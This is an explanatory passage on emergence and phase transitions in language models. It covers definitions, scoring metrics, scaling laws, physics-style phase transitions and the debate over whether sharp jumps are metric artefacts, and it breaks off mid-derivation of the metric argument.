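# Emergence and phase transitions in learning systems, and whether sharp emergence is an artefact of the metric

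## Scale, scores and the meanings of emergence and phase transition

Emergence, in machine learning, is the appearance in large or long-trained neural networks of abilities that smaller or briefly trained networks seem to lack. A plot of such an ability often stays flat, near the level of guessing, and then climbs within a narrow range of network size or training time. Researchers call this climb a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics. They disagree about whether the network really changes at that point, or whether it improves gradually and the jump comes from the scoring rule or from chance differences between training runs. They disagree partly because the literature uses several definitions of emergence, and because most papers on language models do not use "phase transition" in its strict sense.

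### Models, loss and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Training runs the model over a large body of text. Each training step compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable.

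The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The cross-entropy loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

Scale is the size of the training effort. It is commonly measured by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) that training takes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts the 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier language model, but took a similar amount of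 compute to train. Wei and colleagues conclude that no single number captures scale.

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, for how loss falls as scale grows. A simple version is L = E + A·C^(−b), where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 11 per cent. Such fitted curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore forecast a model's loss fairly well, and the dispute about emergence begins when they try to forecast other scores.

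### One question under four scores

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks whether Mercury, Venus, Mars or Jupiter is closest to the Sun, and four models of increasing scale spread their probability over the choices as follows.

| Model | Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter | Accuracy | Probability of correct choice | Loss | Brier score |
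|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.35, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.765 |
| B | 0.38, 0.40, 0.12, 0.10 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.569 |
| C | 0.42, 0.38, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.501 |
| D | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.055 |

Accuracy is 1 if the model's most probable choice is correct and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability of each choice and the truth (1 for Mercury, 0 for the rest). Lower is better, and an even spread over the four choices scores 0.75. Accuracy rises from 0 to 1 between models B and C, where the probability of the correct choice increases by 0.04, but stays at 1 between C and D, where that probability increases by 0.38.

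Accuracy is a threshold metric, while the other three scores are continuous metrics, which change gradually as the probabilities change. The scores do not all carry the same information. A model that gave Mercury 0.42 and Venus the remaining 0.58 would match model C on the probability of the correct choice and on loss, but its Brier score would be 0.673. Its accuracy would be zero, because accuracy depends on the probability of the most likely wrong choice as well as that of the correct one.

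A benchmark averages over many questions, which smooths out the step. If the questions switch from wrong to right at widely different scales, average accuracy rises gradually even though each question jumps. The average rises steeply only if many questions switch at about the same scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) accordingly defines an ability as an average score that depends on the chosen sequence of models, distribution of questions, and metric. Changing any of them gives a different curve, so "arithmetic" has no single curve.

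### What the horizontal axis measures

Papers on emergence plot change along three axes, and a point represents a different kind of object on each. On a plot against scale, each point is a separate model trained from scratch. Developers can afford to train only a handful of sizes, and two neighbouring models also differ in the random choices made in their training runs and sometimes in their data.

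Other researchers hold the network fixed and vary the amount of training data. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) train a very small network from scratch for each dataset size. Studies of large language models rarely vary the amount of data this way, since in many model families, models of every size are trained on the same number of examples.

The third axis is training steps, where all the points come from one network at different moments in its training. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes networks learning small logic and mathematics tasks. After 1,000 steps they fit their training examples perfectly but score almost nothing on new ones. Their score on new examples starts to rise sharply at around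 100,000 steps and is nearly perfect by a million.

A sudden change on one of these axes does not imply a sudden change on another. For example, if a small network abruptly acquires a skill at step 50,000 and a large one does so at step 20,000, both have the skill at step 100,000. A plot against scale at that step shows no jump.

### Onset, steepness, discontinuity and unpredictability

Accounts of emergence tend to run together four properties that a rising score may or may not have.

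Onset is the point at which performance first rises above chance. It depends partly on the length of the test. On 100 four-choice questions, guessing scores 25 per cent on average with a standard error of 4.3 points, so a model must score about 34 per cent before we can be fairly sure that it is doing more than guessing. With 10,000 questions, 26 per cent is enough. A longer test can therefore move the onset to a smaller model even if the models stay the same. Onset also depends on how the models are trained. Wei and colleagues point out that better data may produce the same ability with less compute or fewer parameters.

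How steeply a score appears to rise depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Researchers nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each factor of ten takes up the same width. In the grokking figures above, the rise occupies the last third of a logarithmic axis that runs from 1,000 steps to a million. On an ordinary axis, the flat stretch would take up the first tenth of the plot and the rise the remaining nine tenths, and few people would call it sudden.

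A true discontinuity is a jump with no intermediate values, and stretching the horizontal axis does not remove it. An S-shaped curve passes through every value between bottom and top, however steep it is. A few measured points are not enough to distinguish the two. For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 8 per cent for a model with 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. These scores do not show how a model with 50 billion would perform.

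Unpredictability differs in kind from the other meanings of emergence because it depends on what a forecaster knows and which method they use. *Emergence*, McKenzie's (2025) survey of the concept across the sciences, lists discontinuity among the objective characteristics of emergent phenomena and unpredictability among the subjective ones. A change can be abrupt but predictable, as when water boils, or gradual but unexpected, as when a score rises slowly after forecasters expected it to stay flat. For language models, forecasters usually extrapolate a score from smaller models to larger ones. When accuracy is at chance for all the small models, this method will almost inevitably miss a later rise, though another method might predict it.

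### Definitions of emergence

The modern discussion goes back to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). He accepted that simple fundamental laws govern the world but denied that knowing those laws is enough to rebuild the world from them. Chemistry, for example, breaks no law of particle physics, yet chemists work with concepts that particle physics does not supply. According to Psych Safety's *More Is Different*, the essay ends with Marx on quantitative differences that become qualitative ones.

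McKenzie turns Anderson's point about wholes and parts into a definition, in which a property of a system is emergent if the individual parts do not have it. Shininess is an emergent property of gold because a single gold atom is not shiny. Mass is not emergent, since the mass of the whole is very nearly the sum of the masses of the parts. McKenzie defines emergence only by this kind of novelty and leaves open whether other features that people associate with it, such as order, abruptness or unpredictability, are necessary or sufficient.

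Steinhardt's blog post of January 2022 applied the idea to machine learning. Steinhardt uses emergence for "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale", and reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium is a sharp case, because a chain reaction sustains itself only once there is enough of the metal in one place, while the growth of specialized trades in an economy is a gradual one. The definition is broad enough to include the rise of machine learning itself, which became practical as the price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to around $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. In that example, the system that changed was a research field and its hardware. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "qualitative", so two people can reasonably disagree about whether the same curve shows emergence.

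Wei and colleagues narrowed this to something that can be read off a plot. They call an ability of a language model emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. That definition alone requires only an onset. In the surrounding text, they add that performance stays near random up to a critical threshold of scale and then rises well above it, that extrapolation from small models would not have predicted the rise, and that the change is "also known as a phase transition". In a later discussion of the paper, quoted by Havlík (2025) in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, they say that abilities which improve smoothly with scale do not count, which makes steepness or surprise part of the meaning. Much of the later argument depends on this combination of properties. A critic who shows that a jump was predictable, or that it disappears under another metric, has refuted one of them,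 but it may still be true that small models lack the ability and larger ones have it.

The definition also differs from Anderson's in what it compares. Anderson compares a system with its components, but a model with one billion parameters is a smaller system of the same type as a model with a hundred billion, not a component of it. Physics also compares small and large systems of the same type. For example, a few niobium atoms do not superconduct, but a bulk sample does. Physicists can explain what the many atoms do collectively that the few cannot, whereas a plot of accuracy against scale does not show what the larger model does that the smaller one cannot.

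Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, judge emergence solely by whether a system has a coarse-grained description, meaning a small number of new variables that each summarize many microscopic details and that predict the system's behavior without further reference to those details. Their main example is fluid dynamics. Describing a flowing liquid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one, but the fluid equations predict the flow from a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. In a neural network, the microscopic details are the weights and the activations (the values that pass between units). To show that an ability is emergent, one would have to find a small set of internal variables that explain it and let one ignore the other details.

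Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them typically hold where the term applies:

- a new internal organization that arises as the number of components grows
- a rapid or discontinuous change that brings such an organization with it
- compressed internal representations that the system uses to work better
- new basic elements, a sort of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities
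- the use of capabilities from one task to solve others

Abruptness appears on this list only alongside a new organization, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last control loop, but the resulting leap in performance is no evidence of emergence. The same caution applies to language models because of how they acquire their structure. A crystal gets its properties from simple atoms that interact in simple ways. Training a language model instead adjusts every parameter individually against text that already contains a vast amount of human knowledge, so what looks like a new property of the network may be a property of the text.

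This standard is hard to meet. One candidate Krakauer and colleagues examine is OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Wei's definition does not apply, because no increase in scale was involved, but the network comes close to meeting the stricter definition. They do not conclude that it is emergent, because a later study described the internal model as a large bag of heuristics and the evidence that the network relies on it was weak. They judge the evidence for emergence in language models overall to be suggestive and incomplete.

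Havlík, a philosopher, argues the opposite, that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same full sense as the collective phenomena of physics, chemistry and biology. He starts from the single artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a signal, and which anyone can understand completely. But researchers cannot work out from individual neurons what a network of billions of them will be able to do. They can only find out by training the network and looking. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this weak emergence, where one can derive a property from the underlying dynamics only by simulating them. Havlík adds that networks are so sensitive to small differences that changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the outcome as much as replacing all the initial weights with new random ones.

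From this position Havlík objects that Wei's definition depends too much on appearances. If engineers had only ever built very large models, no one would have seen a small model fail, and by Wei's definition nothing would be emergent, although the networks would be the same as they are now. This is a good objection to any definition that depends on which models someone happened to train. Havlík's own criterion, however, is too broad. If the complexity of the network makes an ability emergent, then nearly every ability qualifies, including those that improve smoothly, and the word no longer helps anyone ask why some scores jump. The claim that system-level abilities cannot be derived from the parts is also stronger than the evidence for it. Researchers have worked out in detail the algorithms inside some small networks, including, as Zhao notes, networks trained on modular addition (adding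 numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock).

Havlík disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues about whether current networks qualify, but they agree that the shape of a performance curve cannot settle the question. The dispute about jumps is mostly about emergence in Wei's sense.

### Phase transitions as physicists define them

Physics defines a phase transition in terms of a control parameter, which the experimenter varies, and an order parameter, whose value shows which phase the system is in. The definition does not depend on whether the change is surprising. For a magnet, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetization, which is zero in the hot phase and non-zero in the cold one. Lavie and colleagues study a network that has to learn to copy the preceding token. It has a single attention layer, the component that determines how much each position in a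 text draws on every other position. Their control parameter is the amount of training data, and one of their order parameters is the strength of the copying pattern in the attention layer.

The system settles where some energy-like quantity is lowest. For the network, this quantity is the sum of two penalties, one for attention patterns that predict the training answers badly and one for patterns that are large or elaborate. More data gives the first penalty more weight, so at some point a structured pattern reduces it by more than it adds to the second. Lavie and colleagues use two simple curves to show how this can happen, in the appendix that sets out their theory. Below, m is the order parameter, S(m) is the energy, and r is a coefficient that falls as the control parameter changes.

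The first curve is S(m) = (r/2)m² + (1/4)m⁴. While r is positive, the curve has a single valley with its bottom at m = 0. At r = 0 the bottom becomes flat. When r is negative, the centre is a hump with a valley on either side, at m = ±√(−r). The valleys lie at ±0.1 when r = −0.01, at ±0.2 when r = −0.04, and at ±0.5 when r = −0.25. This is a second-order, or continuous, phase transition, because the order parameter leaves zero without skipping any value, although its slope there is infinite.

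The second curve has an extra term: S(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + m⁶. While r is large, the only valley is again at zero. When r falls to 0.67, a new pair of valleys opens at about m = ±0.58, higher than the one at zero. They deepen as r falls further. At r = 0.5 they lie at ±0.71 and are as deep as the valley at zero, and below that they are deeper. The lowest point of the curve therefore jumps from 0 to ±0.71, even though the curve itself changes smoothly. This is a first-order, or discontinuous, phase transition. The valley at zero survives until r reaches zero, so a system that can only roll downhill may stay in it for a while, as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A training algorithm may lag in the same way.

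Before a second-order transition, the valley flattens and random fluctuations in the order parameter grow. Before a first-order transition, the system can stay in its old valley without these warning signs until the moment of the change. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of a first-order transition is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. That holds for someone who watches only the order parameter, but their own theory can make even a perfectly discontinuous change predictable. It gives an approximate formula for the amount of data at which the change occurs, and in the worked curve the rival valley already exists at r = 0.67, well before it takes over.

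All of this is exact only for an infinitely large system. In a system with n parts, the probability of finding the order parameter at m is proportional to exp(−n·S(m)). When n is finite, the order parameter fluctuates around the lowest point of S, typically by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, and near a first-order transition it may be in either valley. Any measured average therefore varies smoothly with the control parameter, and the kink or break appears only as n goes to infinity.

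A crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth even in that limit. Whether two states are separated by a transition or a crossover can depend on the route between them. Density jumps at the boundary between liquid and gas, but a liquid can also become a gas without any discontinuity if temperature and pressure follow the right path. McKenzie concludes that a discontinuity need not mark a difference in kind, since liquid and gas differ only in degree. Conversely, glasses and some magnetic materials acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool.

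### Two steep curves, one transition

The only way to tell a phase transition from a steep crossover is to vary the system's size. As an example, suppose a system has n parts, each in either an old state or a new one, and a control parameter x that runs from 0 to 1. The score is the share of parts in the new state.

In the coupled system, all the parts must switch together. Each part contributes x − 0.5 to the energy advantage of the new state, so the total advantage is n(x − 0.5) and the odds of finding the system in the new state are exp(n(x − 0.5)) to 1. The average score is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−n(x − 0.5))). In the independent system, each part switches on its own with probability 1/(1 + exp(−100(x − 0.5))), which is also the average score for any n. Adding parts to this system makes the measured score less noisy but doesn't change the curve of the average score.

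A convenient measure of width is the range of x over which the average score rises from 10 to 90 per cent. This is 2·ln(9)/n, or about 4.4/n, for the coupled system and always 0.044 for the independent system.

| Number of parts, n | Width, coupled system | Width, independent system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.00044 | 0.044 |

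At n = 100 the two average curves are identical, so no one could tell them apart from measurements at that size alone. At n = 10 the coupled system's curve even rises more gently than the other. Yet only the coupled system has a phase transition, because only the rise in its curve narrows towards a step as n grows. Physicists test for this by measuring the same curve at several sizes. In the general form that Zhao gives, the width of the rise shrinks as n^(−1/ν), where the exponent ν depends on the type of transition. The example above has ν = 1, so its width shrinks as 1/n.

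Most uses of "phase transition" in the literature on language models do not attempt this. Wei and colleagues use it for a dramatic change in overall behaviour that one would not have predicted from smaller systems, and Steinhardt uses it for any sharp qualitative change. Zhao considers such claims merely qualitative until someone specifies an order parameter and a limit. Another problem is that the standard plot of accuracy against scale uses scale as both the quantity that varies and the size of the system. A magnet's temperature is separate from its number of atoms, so a physicist can sweep the temperature at one size and then repeat the sweep at a larger size. The standard plot does not allow this. A proper test needs a family of curves, such as accuracy against the amount of training data for networks of several widths. Krakauer and colleagues add that temperature is a single number,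 while the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both.

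## The view that abilities appear at thresholds of scale

In 2022 three groups of researchers argued that language models gain some abilities only above a certain scale, and that tests on smaller models do not predict these abilities. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that developers can forecast a large model's loss but not which tasks it will perform. No version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, guessing gives a score of 25 per cent. Every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, while the 280-billion version scored 60. Google's program-writing models solved 6 per cent of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13 per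 cent at 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous two orders of magnitude in size.

A model's loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly, because a single task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day varies far more than the average for a season. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum. If the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, the probability of the right answer rises from 5 to 90 per cent, but the average loss over the whole text drops by only 0.00003. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with jumps in single tasks, though it is no reason to expect them.

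### Breakthroughness

BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who introduced it, proposed a measure of how suddenly scores rise with model size. The formulas below follow *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). When the models are ordered by size, I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the smaller of those two models has the highest score. A step is the difference between the scores of two neighbouring sizes.

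- Linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)
- Breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

If six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, every step is 10 and both measures equal 5. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, the total rise is the same, but linearity drops to 2.4 and breakthroughness rises to 50, because the one large step raises the mean but not the median.

Breakthroughness depends heavily on which model sizes researchers happened to train. Suppose four more models fill the gap between the last two and score 13, 22, 31 and 40. Breakthroughness falls from 50 to 5.6, even though the underlying curve is the same.

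The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic among the tasks with high breakthroughness. Srivastava and colleagues also noticed that such leaps disappeared under scores that give partial credit. This observation later developed into the objection that sharp emergence is an artefact of the metric.

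### The survey of 2022

Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by eye. Two of them went through 210 tasks and agreed that 67 were emergent. Of these, 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, and 42 only with PaLM, a later Google model. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly, 45 stayed at chance for every model, and 40 fitted none of these groups. They admit that "near-random" is a matter of judgement, and their list sometimes disagrees with the formula, as with the chemical-elements task, which they class as smooth. They found no type of task that reliably emerges, and arithmetic tasks were emergent less often than tasks about analogies or social reasoning.

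Most of their cases use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question without training the model further. The main cases follow.

| Ability | First model clearly above chance | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA, 68 billion | 10²³ |
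| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion; GPT-3, 175 billion; Gopher, 280 billion | 3–5 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering truthfully where people often err) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

They also count a technique as emergent if it helps only once a model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only from about 10²³ training operations. Training on tasks phrased as instructions harmed the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped at about 10²³ training operations. Some thresholds are lower, and training a model to write out its working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters.

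The Word in Context test is stronger evidence than the other cases because researchers had suspected that model design, rather than scale, caused the failures. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers, Brown and colleagues, suspected its left-to-right design. GPT-3 learns only to predict the next token from the text before it, whereas a bidirectional network can use the words on both sides. They proposed training a bidirectional model of similar size. Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also did no better than guessing when trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations. PaLM, a larger model with the same left-to-right design, did better than guessing.

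This comparison is cleaner than most because the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM both trained on 780 billion tokens. The score jumped between them, which shows that the left-to-right design did not rule out the ability and that flat performance across several orders of magnitude is weak evidence of a permanent limit. A bidirectional model might have passed at a much smaller scale.

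Wei and colleagues had only rough ideas about why thresholds should exist. A problem that takes a fixed number of steps in sequence may need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and a network needs enough parameters to store the facts for a quiz on world knowledge. The need for layers would explain a sharp threshold, but the need for storage fits a gradual rise better, because a slightly larger network can store slightly more facts.

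### Logarithmic axes and missing sizes

Critics soon objected that the jumps came from the way researchers drew the plots. Wei replied to them the following year in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

One objection is that a logarithmic axis squeezes a long, gradual rise into a narrow space. Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic plot on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The addition scores are consistent with this, rising by about one percentage point per billion parameters between 6 and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per billion from there to 175 billion. On a linear axis, though, the flat stretch before the rise takes up less than a twentieth of the plot, and most of the climb comes after the spike. Wei defends the logarithmic axis because developers increase scale by multiplying it. Each PaLM model, for example, is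 about eight times the size of the last. This is a sound reason for anyone deciding whether to pay for the next model, but it also means that the steepness of the curve depends on how fast developers choose to grow their models.

Another objection is that performance seems to jump only because there are gaps in size between the models tested. On this view, adding one parameter to a model with a million would surely not raise accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent. Wei accepts this in theory but answers that developers do not have such finely spaced models. Even on a smooth curve, performance stays flat up to some point and then rises, and extending the flat part would not predict the rise. Researchers forecast GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with a thousandth of the compute, but other behaviours were unpredictable, in Wei's words, "even with 2x less compute".

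This reply drops the claim of discontinuity but keeps the claims of onset and unpredictability. The concession is sensible because the 2022 data have wide gaps between model sizes. GPT-3 comes in eight sizes, and the largest has 13 times the parameters of the next. Compute increases 43-fold between the 7 and 280 billion parameter models in the Gopher series, and 66-fold between the 7 and 70 billion parameter models in the Chinchilla series. The whole rise on MMLU happens inside these gaps. For Gopher it averages about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, which a gentle curve could produce. The MMLU results are therefore good evidence of an onset somewhere in the gap, but almost no evidence that the rise is steep.

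Wei also reports the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that a definition of emergence should name a particular model size. Otherwise, nearly every ability counts as emergent, since a model with one or two parameters can do nothing.

### Scores that fall before they rise

Wei's favourite evidence is a set of tasks on which performance gets worse over several increases in model size and then rises sharply. Wei doubts that any change of metric or plot would make these curves look smooth or predictable.

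The tasks come from a contest for cases where larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. One winning task adds a "not" to the question. Another asks the model to copy a sentence that contains a typo, which larger models tend to correct. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times the compute of the largest contest model, on all 11 tasks. As scale increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the trends on those four tasks flat or U-shaped.

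They speculate that each task contains an easier distractor task. For example, when a question has an added "not", a small model guesses. A medium-sized model answers as if the "not" were missing, so it scores below chance. A large model takes the "not" into account.

The contest scored the winning entries by loss, so a threshold metric did not cause the decline. This counts against the view that steady progress always lies behind a flat accuracy curve. The evidence for the upturn is weaker. Wei, Kim and colleagues measured it by accuracy on ten of the tasks, with only four sizes of PaLM. The largest model often did no better than the smallest, and on the questions with an added "not" even the best model stayed near chance. A U-shaped curve can also be smooth, so a forecast that extends the downward part will fail even if performance never jumps.

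Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, think that similar curves are hidden in ordinary benchmarks. They tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty, and used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct choice. Performance on hard questions fell with scale and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions recovered. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct choice and 0.29 to the choice that would be right without the negation.

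Part of this pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo call a question hard if the models below the threshold do badly on it. The smallest models spread their probability almost evenly across the answers, so a question ends up in the hardest group mainly because somewhat larger models give a wrong answer more probability. Performance on such a group will tend to decline from the smallest models to the mid-sized ones. Sorting the questions with one set of models and drawing the curves with another would show how much of the decline remains.

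### One ability behind many

Lu and colleagues (2024) accept that larger models solve more tasks but deny that each task reflects a new ability. They attribute most of the 2022 cases to in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give the example "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12 by following the pattern of adding one to each sum.

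Lu and colleagues ran about 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Berti and colleagues report that without examples in the prompts, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a quiz on Hindu mythology, which needs memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which needs a feel for linguistic form. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, can do many tasks without examples. But these were largely the same tasks that untuned models could do with examples, so Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning gives models another way to trigger in-context learning.

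Three members of the team, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), tested this further in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models and found that the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the untuned versions when those versions were given examples. This supports the theory only weakly. Some tasks are harder than others for any model, so the scores of two competent models would correlate even if they worked in different ways.

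The finding that models need examples in the prompt does not contradict Wei and colleagues, who defined most of their abilities as things a model can do with such examples. Bonial and colleagues themselves say that in-context learning grows more powerful with scale until it reaches a critical point at which a given task becomes solvable. The case for thresholds still stands, but one growing ability may lie behind dozens of them. That matters for anyone who counts emergent abilities or expects each one to arrive independently of the rest.

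The team drew a broader conclusion in a University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), predicting that as these models grew they would be "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". That forecast failed quickly. Berti and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 per cent on PhD-level science questions, above human experts. Models like o3 owe much of their reasoning to reinforcement learning and to longer computation when answering, so their success does not refute the experiments on earlier models, but it does show that those experiments were a poor guide to what developers would build next.

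### Thresholds that move

The survey by Wei and colleagues reports that some abilities appeared at different scales in different models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion was above it, although it used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons. Instruction following first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon achieved it with 11 billion.

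The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, against the 300 billion used for GPT-3. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took a quarter of GPT-3's compute, yet the model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report that MMLU was among them and credit the extra tokens and better filtering of the data. The ability tested by MMLU, which GPT-3 had shown only at 175 billion parameters, thus appeared in a model less than a tenth of the size.

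Scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems, show how much the choice of training data matters. Touvron and colleagues list scores for PaLM and for Minerva, which is PaLM with extra training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific and mathematical text.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 56.5% | 68.5% |

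The extra text is only 5 per cent of the size of PaLM's original training data, yet it lifts the 62-billion-parameter model almost to the level of the 540-billion-parameter model trained without it. LLaMA's scores on the same test are 11.0, 17.8, 35.6 and 50.9 per cent at 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The rise looks steady when the model sizes are only about a factor of two apart.

Developers have since often trained small models for longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the strength of the smaller Llama 3 models to training far beyond the compute-optimal point, which costs more at first but gives a model that is cheaper to run. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of thousands of openly available models. On a group of benchmarks that includes MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the gains from size levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. In 2022,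 models of that size scored at chance on MMLU. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of their 12 benchmarks, but they pooled models that differ in data and training, which would smooth out any jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families.

Du and colleagues propose that abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a threshold. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, GSM8K and the Chinese counterparts of both, all three models scored at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. At equal loss, the models performed about equally well whatever their size. This explains why a small model can overtake a large one, since longer training lowers its loss too. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports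 something similar for six BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness, where accuracy rose sharply once the loss on held-out text fell below about 2.1.

The figure of 2.2 is not universal, however, because loss depends on how a model splits text into tokens and on which text it predicts. Du and colleagues held both fixed. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models had the same loss but dramatically different abilities after a shift in the kind of text. A loss threshold can therefore help a developer who keeps the same data and tokens from one model to the next, but it does not carry over to a competitor's models.

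## The view that the metric creates the jump

On BIG-Bench tasks where accuracy jumped, the log-probability that models gave to the correct answer had already been rising smoothly. According to Wei, Srivastava and colleagues noticed this when they introduced the benchmark. Wei and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on six tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six, but their loss on the correct answers was already falling as the models grew.

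Wei and colleagues inferred that accuracy can hide progress in small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further, arguing that many reported jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric, and partly from tests with too few questions, while the models improve gradually.

### From a smooth loss to a late rise

Their argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

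loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is p = exp(−loss). Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

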